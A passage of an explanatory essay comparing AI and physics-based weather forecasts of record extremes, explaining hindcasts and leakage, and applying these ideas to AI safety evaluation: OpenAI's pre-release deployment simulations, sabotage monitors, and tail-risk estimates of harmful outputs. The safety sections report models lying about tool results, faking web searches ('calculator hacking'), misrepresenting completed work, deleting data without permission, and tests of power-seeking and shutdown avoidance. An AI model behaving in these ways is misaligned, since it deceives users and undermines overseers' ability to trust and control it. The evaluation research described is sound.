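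One reason is that Zhang and colleagues took the old records from ERA5 even when they counted new records in the operational analysis. ERA5 has a resolution of 31 kilometres and the operational analysis 9 kilometres, so a warm valley may appear in the operational analysis but be averaged with the surrounding mountains in ERA5. The valley can then break its ERA5 record on a fairly ordinary hot day. The effect can be much larger for wind, for which they counted 53,345 records in 2020 with ERA5 and 338,235 with the operational analysis.

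The choice of reference also changed the rankings. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, which their developers had adapted to the operational analysis, clearly beat ENS when that analysis was the reference. With ERA5 as the reference, the results were mixed, and ENS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Most of the AI models' disadvantage came from records that appeared only in the operational analysis. The AI models had given these records a high probability, which counted as success under the operational analysis but as false alarms under ERA5. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020.

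Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they repeated the April comparison on a coarser grid. For the same forecasts of heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but larger errors when scored against the operational analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference. Its advantage on the strength of record winds is therefore the part of the April result that has held up best, although it still comes from scoring only the observed records.

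Weather stations offer a more independent check, though both reconstructions use their data. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and defined records from each station's own history. For these records, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than ENS's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. But 50–52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ENS. The AI models still did better than ENS, but by less than in the gridded comparison, and all the ensembles missed far more records, partly because a grid cell averages over an area and a thermometer measures one spot.

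*Building Trust in AI models for Extreme Weather* (McGovern, 2025) describes a shared benchmark, Extreme Weather Bench, that uses station data for heatwaves and cold spells. McGovern warns that models that use only ERA5 do not estimate an event's true intensity. The benchmark consists of high-impact events from 2020 to 2024, so it needs a companion test on ordinary days to count false alarms.

### Why the published review still favours physics

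In November 2026, Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compared AI and physics-based forecasts of extremes, and concluded that physics-based models are still generally better for record-breaking events. Only a handful of the papers dealt with such events explicitly, and the April study was the only systematic global test among them. Almost all the tests on record-breaking events used AI models that were trained on squared error and give a single forecast. The review excluded preprints, so it didn't cover the June and October papers described above, but Messori and colleagues mention that unpublished results conflict.

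The review's case studies are more mixed than its conclusion. In December 2022, a cold front on the US High Plains lowered the temperature by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than the operational physics-based models, but they didn't reproduce the sharp drop. GraphCast and AIFS forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. They may have learned from similar storms elsewhere. A local record can therefore be a poor test of whether a global model can forecast an event unlike any in its training data.

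For heat, the ensemble comparisons are better evidence than the April study, because they compare forecasts of the same kind and count false alarms. They suggest the best AI ensembles were at least as good as ENS on heat records in 2022. But both comparisons covered only that year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of ENS. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, which varies smoothly and provides many cases. Neither comparison tested extreme rainfall, and the results for wind depended on the model. The review's conclusion remains reasonable for the strength of record winds in single forecasts.

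### Typical runs and worst runs in AI evaluations

Evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities can produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose evaluators run two models 100 times each on a simulated ten-step cyberattack. Model A completes five steps every time. Model B completes three steps in 95 of the runs and all ten in the other 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 5 | 3.35 |
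| Most steps completed in any run | 5 | 10 |
| Runs that complete the attack | 0% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one complete attack in 20 independent attempts | about 0% | 64% |

A leaderboard of average scores would rank A as the more capable attacker, but only B ever completed the attack. The average suits a company that wants to know how much work a model will do on a typical day. Someone deciding whether the model needs safeguards against attackers should look at the last two rows, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Publishing only the average is like judging a weather model's forecasts of records by its error over all days.

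Evaluators also have to report the number of runs alongside the best result from any run, since more attempts give a model more chances to do something unusual. If they had run B only ten times, they would have had a 60% chance of seeing no complete attack.

Rankings can also reverse because of where developers set a cut-off. Suppose two monitors differ as HRES and Aurora do. One catches 53 of 100 sabotage attempts and raises 99 false alarms, while the other catches 27 and raises 11. The first would rank higher by attempts caught, and the second by the share of alarms that were correct. But they might be equally good at telling sabotage from ordinary work. To find out, evaluators could adjust the cut-offs until both monitors flag the same number of sessions, then compare how many attempts each catches.

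Evaluators also need to check who or what decides which runs count as severe. A language model grader might favour models from its own developer, much as the operational analysis can favour HRES. A second grader might give a largely different set of severe cases, as ERA5 did for the heat records. Evaluators can test for this by repeating the ranking with a different grader and having people review a random sample of the runs, including some that neither grader marked as severe.

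## Hindcasts: testing a method on the past

The studies of record-breaking weather in 2020 and 2022 tested models on years that were already over. A hindcast, or reforecast, is a forecast made now for a past date using only what was known then. Hindcasts let meteorologists test a new model on decades of weather without waiting decades for the results.

Hindcasts are easy to confuse with other uses of past data. The table shows how they differ, using the windstorm that struck western Europe on 26 December 1999 as an example.

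| | When it is made | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time forecast | A week before the storm | The model and observations available on 19 December 1999 |
| Hindcast | Today | Today's model and observations up to 19 December 1999 |
| Reanalysis | Today | Observations of the storm itself |
| Fit to past data | Today | The storm's recorded winds, as a target for adjusting the model |

Only real-time forecasts and hindcasts test whether a model can predict a storm. A reanalysis describes weather that instruments have already measured. A model's close fit to past data is weak evidence that it can predict, because a flexible enough model can match almost any record.

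### Why weather services rerun the past

Weather services replace their models too often for any version to build up a long record. According to ECMWF's *Detailed model description*, one version ran from November 2024 to May 2026. In those 18 months, a town would have had only five or six days of the heavy rain that falls on 1% of days. ECMWF therefore also runs the current version over the past 20 years, starting from eight fixed dates in most months. This gives about 1,900 hindcasts at each lead time, which would include about 19 days of such rain.

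ECMWF produces these hindcasts continuously, alongside its live forecasts. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) instead made one large archive for version 12 of its global ensemble. *GEFSv12 Reforecast Dataset for Supporting Subseasonal and Hydrometeorological Applications*, by Guan, Zhu and colleagues, describes daily hindcasts for the 31 years from 1989 to 2019. To save computing time, NOAA used 5 runs on most days and 11 on Wednesdays, while the live ensemble has 31 runs. An ensemble of five can only give probabilities in steps of 20%, so it gives little information about small risks on any one day.

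Hindcasts also help forecasters correct a model's systematic errors. If hindcasts for a valley have been 2 °C too warm on average a week ahead, forecasters can subtract 2 °C from today's forecast for next week. But this works only if the hindcasts and the live forecasts start from similar data. An earlier set of NOAA hindcasts started from one analysis for the years up to 2010 and another for later years. Guan and colleagues report that the switch changed the temperature bias, especially at short lead times. A correction based on the older years could have been wrong for live forecasts.

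### The model climate and the Extreme Forecast Index

ECMWF also uses hindcasts to work out what is normal for its model, which it calls the model climate. According to ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate*, the model climate for each place, time of year and lead time contains 1,980 values. These come from 11 runs for each of 9 start dates within a five-week period, in each of 20 years.

Before 2015 there were only 500 values, from five runs on five dates in each year. ECMWF's slides on this older version use the 1999 storm as an example, with a 99th percentile for daily peak gusts of 30–35 metres per second one day ahead but only 21–25 seven days ahead. A likely reason is that all five runs started on the day the storm struck predicted it. Five values are 1% of 500, so one storm could set the 99th percentile by itself. In the current version, a storm that affected a single start date would supply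 at most 11 of the 1,980 values, or 0.6%. But those values come from only 180 start dates, so they are far from 1,980 independent cases.

Forecasters compare each new ensemble with the model climate to find unusual weather. ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index* gives the example of a 30% chance of more than 20 millimetres of rain in six hours in July, which would be extreme in Cairo but not in New Delhi. The comparison also cancels some of the model's bias. If the model always makes gusts too weak, they are too weak in both the forecast and the model climate, so an unusually strong gust still stands out.

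The Extreme Forecast Index summarises this comparison on a scale from −1 to +1. *Detection of Abnormal Weather with an Extreme Forecast Index* introduced it in 2002, when its model climate came from an accumulation of daily forecasts. The formula now in use is

EFI = (2/π) ∫ (p − F(p)) ÷ √(p(1 − p)) dp, for p from 0 to 1,

where F(p), as ECMWF (2015) defines it, is the proportion of ensemble members below the p quantile of the model climate. The square root gives more weight to the two ends of the distribution.

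The formula is easier to understand as an average over the ensemble members. A member that is higher than a fraction q of the values in the model climate contributes (4/π) arcsin(√q) − 1. This is 0 for a member at the median, 0.59 at the 90th percentile, 0.87 at the 99th, and 1 for a member above every value.

In ECMWF's experience, values of 0.5 to 0.8 usually mean unusual weather is likely, and higher values mean very unusual or extreme weather. The index is not a probability, though. If half the members predict median rain and the other half predict rain at the 99th percentile, the index is only 0.44. A 50% chance of weather that normally has a 1% chance would fall short of "unusual", so forecasters need to look at the probabilities too. The index also can't show how far a forecast goes beyond the model's own records. ECMWF publishes a second index, the Shift of Tails, which compares the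 extremes of the two distributions.

### What spoils a hindcast

A hindcast is a fair test only if no information from the forecast period has reached the model. Researchers call a breach of this condition leakage. The most obvious source is training data. If an AI weather model was trained on data from 2020, a hindcast for 2020 would test it on weather that was in its training data.

Developers avoid this by holding out whole years. Holding out random days would not be enough, because training data that includes 12 July and 14 July contains a lot of information about the 13th. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were trained on data from 1979 to 2017, so the April 2026 study of record-breaking weather could test them on 2020. But a fair test period for one model may not be fair for another. The 2020–2024 events in Extreme Weather Bench all come after those two models' training data ends, but some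 would overlap with the training data of a model trained on data up to 2022. Salient, a company that sells long-range forecasts, has hindcasts going back to 2000, but it trained its own model on data from 1979 to 2019, so customers should judge that model only on its hindcasts from 2020 onwards.

The starting data can also leak later information into a hindcast. Hindcasts usually start from a reanalysis, which includes observations that arrived too late for a real forecast. The ERA5 reanalysis combines observations in 12-hour windows, so its estimate of the atmosphere at midnight can include measurements taken several hours later. A model that starts from this estimate has a small advantage over any live forecast.

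Corrections applied to the forecasts also need to be fitted to data that is not used for scoring. For the main results of their June 2026 comparison, Biegert and colleagues fitted the corrections to the same year they scored.

A held-out year also becomes less informative each time developers look at the results and change the model. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions on the same test year, and luck typically moves each score by 2%. The best score will be almost 4% better than average by luck alone. Many teams now report results for 2020 or 2022, so the models that become well known may do so partly because of luck in those years. This is less of a problem for physics-based models because they have fewer adjustable settings, but their developers also know what the past weather was.

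Leakage is harder to prevent with language models. Their training text may contain the answer to a question about last year's election, and a web search limited to old dates can return pages edited after those dates. Paleka and colleagues count such leaks among the main reasons to distrust published results on how well language models forecast.

### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

AI companies can run something close to a hindcast on the conversations people had with their earlier models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this for the GPT-5 series:

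1. The team takes a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A grader model checks the replies for each known behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
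5. Once people are using the new model, the same graders check a sample of its real conversations, and the team compares the two rates.

The study covered 20 behaviours, from hateful content to lying about what a tool returned. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with file attachments. The rates therefore describe only part of the models' use.

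Williams and colleagues count three earlier releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as retrospective. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the series, so it mainly supplied the conversations for forecasting GPT-5.1. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are true hindcasts, since the team made them after those models were in use. The team finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

The retrospective audit also found a new behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The audit would have detected this before release. That is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, which OpenAI already knew about when it ran the test.

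### How good the forecasts were

The forecasts were good at predicting which behaviours would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among types of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

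Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were on extremist content, because none of the models produced any on that test. In real use, the rate of extremist content changed by a factor of 2.5 or more with each new release. Without this category, the simulation would succeed in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still does better, but by a smaller margin.

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three newer models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which behaviours are usually common and which are rare. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, while assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87. The typical error was also about the same for both methods, a factor of 1.5.

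Overall, the simulation did not beat the no-change forecast, which is the equivalent of persistence in meteorology. The simulation had the better logarithmic score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. A test for an overall advantage gave p = 0.66, so an average result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time if neither method had an advantage.

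These are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

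The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a no-change forecast could not have done. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, when it became three times as common. Someone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 could not have known which of these forecasts to trust.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, emphasises behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of these 11 behaviours, but on only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change. Selecting the ones that did puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, which is a form of the forecaster's dilemma. A developer who trusted the simulation would also have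 reacted to some changes that did not happen.

### The forecasts changed after release

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected two errors in the baseline figures. The paper gives the results at each stage.

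| Forecasts | Better than no change | p | Better than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team deserves credit for publishing this history, including the correction that made its method look worse. But only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and they weren't clearly better than either baseline. The April forecasts are closer to a careful hindcast. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision.

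The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline for predicting exact rates. They measure how often a model fails on hard cases, so the team had to convert the results into everyday rates. For each behaviour, the team fitted a line through the results for only three earlier models, which can easily give a poor prediction for a fourth.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast could be wrong because the simulation differed from the real ChatGPT, or because people started different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations. Any difference between that simulation and real use must come from the simulated environment (or from chance), since the model and the conversations are the same. To measure the effect of the change in prompts, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to these openings with its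 replies to openings from GPT-5.2 conversations.

The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel out. If the environment makes a behaviour look a quarter as common as it is, and the older prompts make it look twice as common as it is, the forecast will be half the true rate. A forecast can therefore be fairly accurate even when both of its components are wrong.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they say they have since fixed it.

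Tool use is harder to simulate. A model that searches the web during a simulation gets today's pages instead of those available during the original conversation, and an unreleased coding agent could do damage if it had access to live systems. For 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real run out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model could use the original run, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network access.

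Prompts matter less, but they change over time. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model than between successive models. This suggests developers should use the most recent conversations. But OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all the variation.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main paper's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The public data worked much worse for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in older chats.

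### Keeping the forecasts comparable

OpenAI has continued to use the method but has had difficulty checking its forecasts. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI warned that the simulated rates probably had a meaningful bias. In the later card for GPT-5.6, it said it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with real use because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. Weather services also change their models often, but they can rerun the new version over the same past dates. OpenAI could do something similar by keeping the old simulation, or by repeating the earlier forecasts with the new one.

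For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI simulated both the new model and the old one, rather than comparing a simulation of the new model with real use of the old one. This is useful because some of the simulation's bias cancels out, as it does when ECMWF compares a forecast with the model climate. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. It used a significance level of 0.1 without adjusting for the number of behaviours tested, so about one in ten unchanged behaviours could appear to have changed.

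OpenAI also simulated its own staff using GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted more cases of serious misbehaviour in coding tasks, such as deleting data without permission, and monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of the next major model with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

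OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at the scale of its study, to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues therefore leave such risks to other methods, including tests that deliberately provoke failures. A new model may also have abilities that nobody tried to use in the old conversations, and simulating more of those conversations wouldn't reveal them.

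### Retesting old models with new tools

Hindcasts could also measure how much a test underestimated a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI describes its capability results for GPT-5.5 as a lower bound on what the model could do. Evaluators could estimate how far such results fall short by giving a model the same tasks they gave it a year ago, but with today's tools and prompts.

Evaluators who retest an old model with new tools would also need to repeat the original test with the old ones. Suppose a model completed 30% of the tasks in 2025, and in 2026 it completes 33% with the old tools and 48% with the new ones. The new tools account for 15 of the 18 percentage points of improvement. The other 3 must come from something else, such as luck or a change in the grading. Williams and colleagues used the same reasoning to separate errors in the environment from changes in the prompts.

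Evaluators could use these gaps from several old models to set a safety margin. If the gaps after one year were 5, 8, 12, 15 and 25 points, and a new model scored 40%, only the largest gap would put it above a 60% threshold. Five cases are too few for a reliable probability, but they are better evidence than a general statement that the test gives a lower bound. Evaluators should measure the gap after the same interval for every model, just as meteorologists compare forecasts at the same lead time.

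Retests have their own forms of leakage. People may have published solutions to the tasks since the original test, and the new tools might find them. A newer model might have written the supporting software and put some of its own knowledge into it. The choice of prompts can also exaggerate the gap between older and newer models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of the harmful requests in a new set of attacks, but says this was expected because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models.

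Evaluators also need the original model. OpenAI notes in the same card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first tested.

Even a change in scoring can alter the results. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI recalculated five models' scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, adding a penalty for long answers. GPT-5.1 scored highest before the penalty, at 64.2, and lowest after it, at 50.9. A retest should therefore change the tools and the scoring separately.

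Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the subjects of two of the precautionary declarations described earlier, would be good models to retest first. Such retests could provide the missing counts of hits, misses and false alarms.

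## Estimating events rarer than any in the test

Suppose a company tries 1,000 randomly chosen prompts on its model and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is r, the chance of getting none is (1 − r)^1000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.003. The company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A rate just under that limit would mean almost 3,000 harmful answers in a million uses.

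After N clean trials the limit is about 3 ÷ N, so it takes about 3 million clean trials to show that a rate is below one in a million. Even that rate may be too high, because people send language models billions of queries a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million failure rate that receives a million queries a day would produce about one harmful answer a day.

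Engineers who design flood defences have a similar problem, because a levee may have to hold back a flood higher than any on record. But they know whether the levee held each year, and river gauges also record how high the water rose, including the near misses. A pass-or-fail test of an AI model doesn't record how close the model came to failing.

### Return levels and the three kinds of tail

A "100-year flood", which hydrologists call the 100-year return level, is a water level that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. The name is misleading, since a house at that level has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. A gauge with 50 years of data can't measure a 1% annual chance directly, so hydrologists use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the highest measurements.

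They choose those measurements in one of two ways. The block maxima method keeps the highest value from each year. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of only three types of distribution, whatever distribution the individual values came from. The other method keeps every value above a high threshold, so a year with three great storms contributes three values. The amounts by which values exceed the threshold then approximately follow

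P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail, in which every extra 10 millimetres of rain divides the probability by the same factor. This corresponds to the Gumbel type of block maximum. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail (the Fréchet type), in which very large values are much more likely. A negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit (the Weibull type). Rainfall and floods often have heavy tails, while high temperatures usually appear to have a limit.

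Suppose a town gets more than 50 millimetres of rain in a day about once a year, and σ is 10 millimetres. The town's return levels then depend on the shape of the tail.

| Tail | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (ξ = −0.2) | 68 mm | 80 mm | 87 mm |
| Exponential (ξ = 0) | 73 mm | 96 mm | 119 mm |
| Heavy (ξ = 0.2) | 79 mm | 126 mm | 199 mm |

The 10-year levels are so close that a few decades of data might not show which row is right, but the 1,000-year levels differ by more than a factor of two.

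All three rows also assume that the same process causes ordinary and extreme floods. If melting snow floods a river every spring, and a hurricane reaches the valley once in 200 years, you can't estimate the hurricane's flood from 50 years of snowmelt floods.

### Finding near misses in a language model

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found an equivalent of the water level in the chance that one fixed prompt produces a given behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses 9,999 times may get a harmful answer on the next attempt.

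Prompts that pass a single test often still have a small chance of eliciting a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to several models without trying to get round their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, always using the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

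The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts, such as 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will get in use.
2. Measure p for each prompt.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity and fit a straight line. The highest score of 1,000 counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 score, the second highest as 2 in 1,000, and so on.
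5. Extend the line to the rarity of interest, such as 1 in 100,000.

The forecast is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the line passes through p = 0.0001 (10⁻⁴) for the 1-in-100 prompt and p = 0.001 (10⁻³) for the 1-in-1,000 prompt. Because the scores lie on a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by the same number, in this case three quarters.

| Rarity of the prompt | Exponent | p | Score |
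|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −4 | 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.006 | −1.64 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.69 | 0.02 | −1.36 |

The riskiest prompt in a test of 1,000 prompts would therefore fail about once in 1,000 attempts, but the riskiest of 100,000 would fail about once in 50. The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1. A straight line through log p would multiply p by ten at each step and soon give probabilities above 1.

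A straight line is the right choice if the scores have an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues support this assumption with extreme value theory and with an analogy to the regular improvement of language models during training. But the theory allows three kinds of tail, and the analogy doesn't prove that the tail is exponential, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it works.

Evaluators can also use the same line to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers many prompts once each. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

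### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts. They used the results from a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger sample.

86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes tested. A factor of ten is a wide margin for someone deciding whether to release a model, since a forecast of 2% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off.

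The method still did better than a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling answers. A model can give the same information in many other words, so that probability understates the true risk. In a smaller test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

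They also tested multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 different sets of instructions for the model. The line's average error in p was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage was much smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. Its average error in those cases was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline.

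Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. The rainfall example suggests this is optimistic, because two tails that look alike at one level of rarity can differ greatly for events a few factors of ten rarer. So a method that has worked for 90,000 prompts may fail for 9 billion.

### Why the line can fail

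In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out where the errors come from. Some are due to chance. The highest score in a test of 1,000 prompts is treated as a 1-in-1,000 score, but it might be 1-in-300 or 1-in-5,000. When the tail is exponential and the line is fitted to ten scores, this chance error tends to make the forecast slightly too high.

The forecast is also wrong if the tail curves. It is too high if the scores rise more slowly than a straight line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. For example, if the town's rainfall had the heavy tail but someone assumed an exponential one, they would expect 119 millimetres once in 1,000 years, when the right figure was 199.

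The most serious errors come from rare kinds of input that the test didn't include. In the worked example, suppose that 1 in 5,000 real prompts is in an unusual code, and that the model gives harmful answers to half of these. A test of 1,000 random prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the evaluator would forecast a highest p of about 0.02 among 100,000 prompts, but about 20 of those prompts would have a p of 0.5. As with the hurricane in the snowmelt valley, a better way of drawing the line would not fix this error.

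Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on real prompts labelled toxic in WildChat. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result that the line usually didn't underestimate the risk. The results probably differ because Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts about a substance from the same instruction, which made the prompts fairly similar. WildChat's prompts came from many people with different aims, so they are more likely to include rare kinds of prompt. If this explanation is right, the WildChat result is the better guide to public use, although an offensive first word is a much milder failure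 than instructions for a weapon.

### Training the model to be predictable

Developers can change a model to make it easier to forecast, an option meteorologists don't have with the atmosphere. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the straight-line forecast is accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

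A model can become more predictable by failing more consistently. In an early version of the training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

They tested this version in two artificial settings. In one, a small language model has to keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. In the other, a software agent has to cross a grid without stepping into traps. In both, the worst cases were of a rare kind that was usually missing from the small test set. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new cases.

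| | Training for predictability | Training only to reduce risk | Correcting the forecast only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password game | 60 | under 6 | under 6 |
| Grid with traps | 14 | 15 | 6 |
| Grid, with a correction added after training | 52 | 26 | – |

In the password game, both kinds of training also cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. A leak that improbable would never happen in practice, so it hardly matters how accurate its forecast is. The more useful result may come from a gentler version of the training that changes the model as little as possible. This version cut the total squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. On the WildChat prompts, forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets.

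A model could also lower its score without becoming safer, because the score covered only the first word of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 in which the leak came only after the first word, and in none after training.

This result is promising, but it doesn't solve the problem of unknown kinds of input. The training data included the rare prompts that were missing from the small test sets, and the new cases were of the same kinds the model had trained on. A developer who had never thought of coded prompts couldn't include them in the training data. Schwarzer and Niekum also haven't tried the method on models larger than 8 billion parameters.

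### Searching for rare failures directly

An evaluator can avoid some extrapolation by making failures more common during the test and correcting the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues do this for one prompt at a time. They alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample its answers, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

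Suppose the altered model gives certain harmful answers 1,000 times as often as the original. Each one counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. If 50 of 500 answers sampled from the altered model are of this kind, the estimate for the original model is 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably have produced none. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, weighted estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from ordinary sampling.

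In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead search over prompts, looking for ones that make a model write far too much. They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest answers. They then make small changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer is at least as long as the shortest of those 100 answers. They keep the top tenth of the new set and repeat. Each round reaches prompts about ten times rarer than the last.

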